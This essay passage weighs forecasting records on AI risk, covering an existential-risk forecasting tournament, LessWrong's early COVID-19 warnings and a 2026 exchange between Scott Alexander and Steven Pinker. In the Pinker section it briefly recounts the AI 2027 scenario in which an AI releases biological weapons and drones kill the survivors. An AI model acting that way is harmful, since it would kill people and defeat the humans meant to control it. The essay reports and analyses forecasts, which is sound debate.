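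The best comparison between worried and unworried forecasters comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included superforecasters, who had top records in earlier short-range forecasting tournaments, and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They made forecasts on many questions, argued with each other and could win prizes for accuracy and persuasion.

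By mid-2025 the answers to 38 questions were known. Both groups had underestimated AI, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* forecasting tournament reports. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
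| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four results all reflect the same surprise, which was how quickly language models improved. The combined likelihood ratio in favour of the experts is therefore probably closer to the ratio for a single question, which ranges from about 2 to 4. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65, but that would be valid only if the results were independent.

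When all 38 questions are counted, the experts' lead disappears and the two groups are almost equally accurate. Both expected green technology to develop faster than it did, and the experts were further off. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

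The worried side's forecasts look better on the four AI questions, but not across all 38. The AI questions are more relevant to judging forecasts about AI, but four related results are a small sample, and they favour anyone who tends to expect fast progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a later survey in which people who expected powerful AI soon also predicted faster progress on benchmarks. That tendency would have helped them in the tournament, but not on the survey's software test, where the typical forecast for the end of 2025 was 88% and the actual score was 81%.

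The groups disagreed much more about extinction, which the organisers defined as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing it by 2100, and the median expert gave it 3%. Months of argument barely changed anyone's mind. In 2023 Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten that the organisers had gone back to a few participants that May, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and that most had kept their estimates.

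Even waiting until 2100 would hardly settle this. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of surviving until then and the experts gave it 97%, so survival would favor the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only 1.03.

The Institute therefore checked whether people who were more accurate on the 38 questions had different views about long-range risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So neither the superforecasters' reputation for accuracy nor worried people's better forecasts of benchmarks shows who is right about the danger. A link might still appear when more answers are known in 2030. One question due then is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and experts 9%.

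These results don't measure LessWrong's accuracy directly, because the experts were not a sample of its members, many of whom would put the risk far above 3%. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster and LessWrong user who took part and was more worried than most, wrote that the organisers seemed to have chosen experts for their publications on one of the risks. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only some of the participants.

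McCluskey also thought the debates spread people's attention over too many questions. Many superforecasters told him that recent progress in AI was hype, like earlier waves of excitement, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Progress since then suggests they were wrong about the hype. But that may not have been their main reason for thinking the risk was low, because when the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of extinction rose only to 1%.

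Alexander had put the risk of extinction at 33%. The results troubled him because he could not blame them on bad incentives or ignorance of statistics. McCluskey's account of the sceptics' arguments made him less willing to defer to the sceptics. He ended up at 20 to 25%, and joked that he could not make himself go any lower.

### Early warnings about COVID-19

The community's warnings about COVID-19 could be checked within weeks. In his late February 2020 essay *Seeing the Smoke*, the blogger Jacob Falkovich urged LessWrong's readers to prepare. The title refers to an experiment in which people ignored smoke because the others in the room did. The World Health Organization first described the outbreak as a pandemic on March 11. On February 20, a group of superforecasters had given only a 3% chance that there would be more than 200,000 cases a month later, but the total did exceed 200,000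 by then.

Some members regard the forum's early response to COVID-19 as the best evidence that its habits work. It does suggest that they were willing to act on an alarming trend before most people around them. But they were not ahead of everyone, since the World Health Organization had declared an international emergency on January 30, 2020, and share prices were already falling when Falkovich's essay appeared. Nobody seems to have counted how often members warned about outbreaks that came to nothing.

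Forecasting the epidemic was also more like forecasting AI benchmarks than forecasting extinction, because anyone could see cases doubling every few days, and earlier epidemics showed what might follow.

### Pinker and Alexander

In the autumn of 2026, Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker, who has disputed stories of AI catastrophe since at least his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, declined and wrote an open letter in the magazine Quillette instead. According to a Chinese news summary, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, he admitted that he had underestimated what language models could do and how recklessly companies would release them, but he still thought that stories of doom confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate.

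In his reply, Alexander reviewed Pinker's record, writing that Pinker had doubted since 2019 that AI would become much more intelligent. In a 2022 argument with Alexander, Pinker guessed that larger models wouldn't learn to solve simple problems, such as adding one trophy to two others, but GPT-4 solved them easily. In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said he doubted that AI would improve exponentially. Alexander pointed out that an OpenAI model had since solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

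Pinker (2026) responded by citing Alexander's record in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. He opens with the passage of *AI 2027* in which an AI releases biological weapons and drones kill the survivors. He notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. He also notes that the authors' most likely year, 2027, was then about six weeks away, though he mentions that their medians were later.

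Alexander and Pinker each chose the part of the other's record that looked worst. The three statements Alexander chose from several years of Pinker's writing are a small, selected sample, and Pinker gave no probabilities with them. But Pinker's admission that he had underestimated language models suggests that they are fairly typical. Pinker's choice is less fair. Even in the most pessimistic version of *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in 2027 but does not kill humanity until mid-2030, so humanity's survival through 2027 would not contradict the story. Alexander and his colleagues also expected many of its details to be wrong.

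Alexander and Pinker are largely arguing about different forecasts. Alexander has a strong case that Pinker was wrong about how capable AI would become, and that people should therefore distrust Pinker if he names another limit. That does not refute Pinker's claim that a very capable AI need not want to dominate anyone. Pinker can mock a vivid story about extinction, but the story's predicted date has not arrived, and mocking it does not show that a capable AI would be safe.

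### What being right about speed can support

Forecasts of catastrophe depend partly on how soon powerful AI arrives. If it comes sooner, researchers have less time to learn how to control it, and people can no longer take comfort in the argument that it will never arrive. People who predicted the current boom have also shown that they understand something about the technology that many others missed.

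These reasons justify a fairly small change. For example, if it became certain that people could build the relevant kind of AI by 2070 and nothing else changed, Carlsmith's original estimate would rise only from 5% to about 8%, and Soares's from 69% to about 81%. Almost all of the gap between the estimates would remain, because Carlsmith and Soares disagree about whether people can control such systems and recover from mistakes.

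Alexander's numbers follow the same pattern. He put the chance of extinction at 33% before he saw the tournament's results and at 20 to 25% afterwards. According to IT之家, his estimate was 20% in June 2026. Over those three years AI became able to do many of the things Pinker had doubted it could, and Alexander's estimate did not rise.
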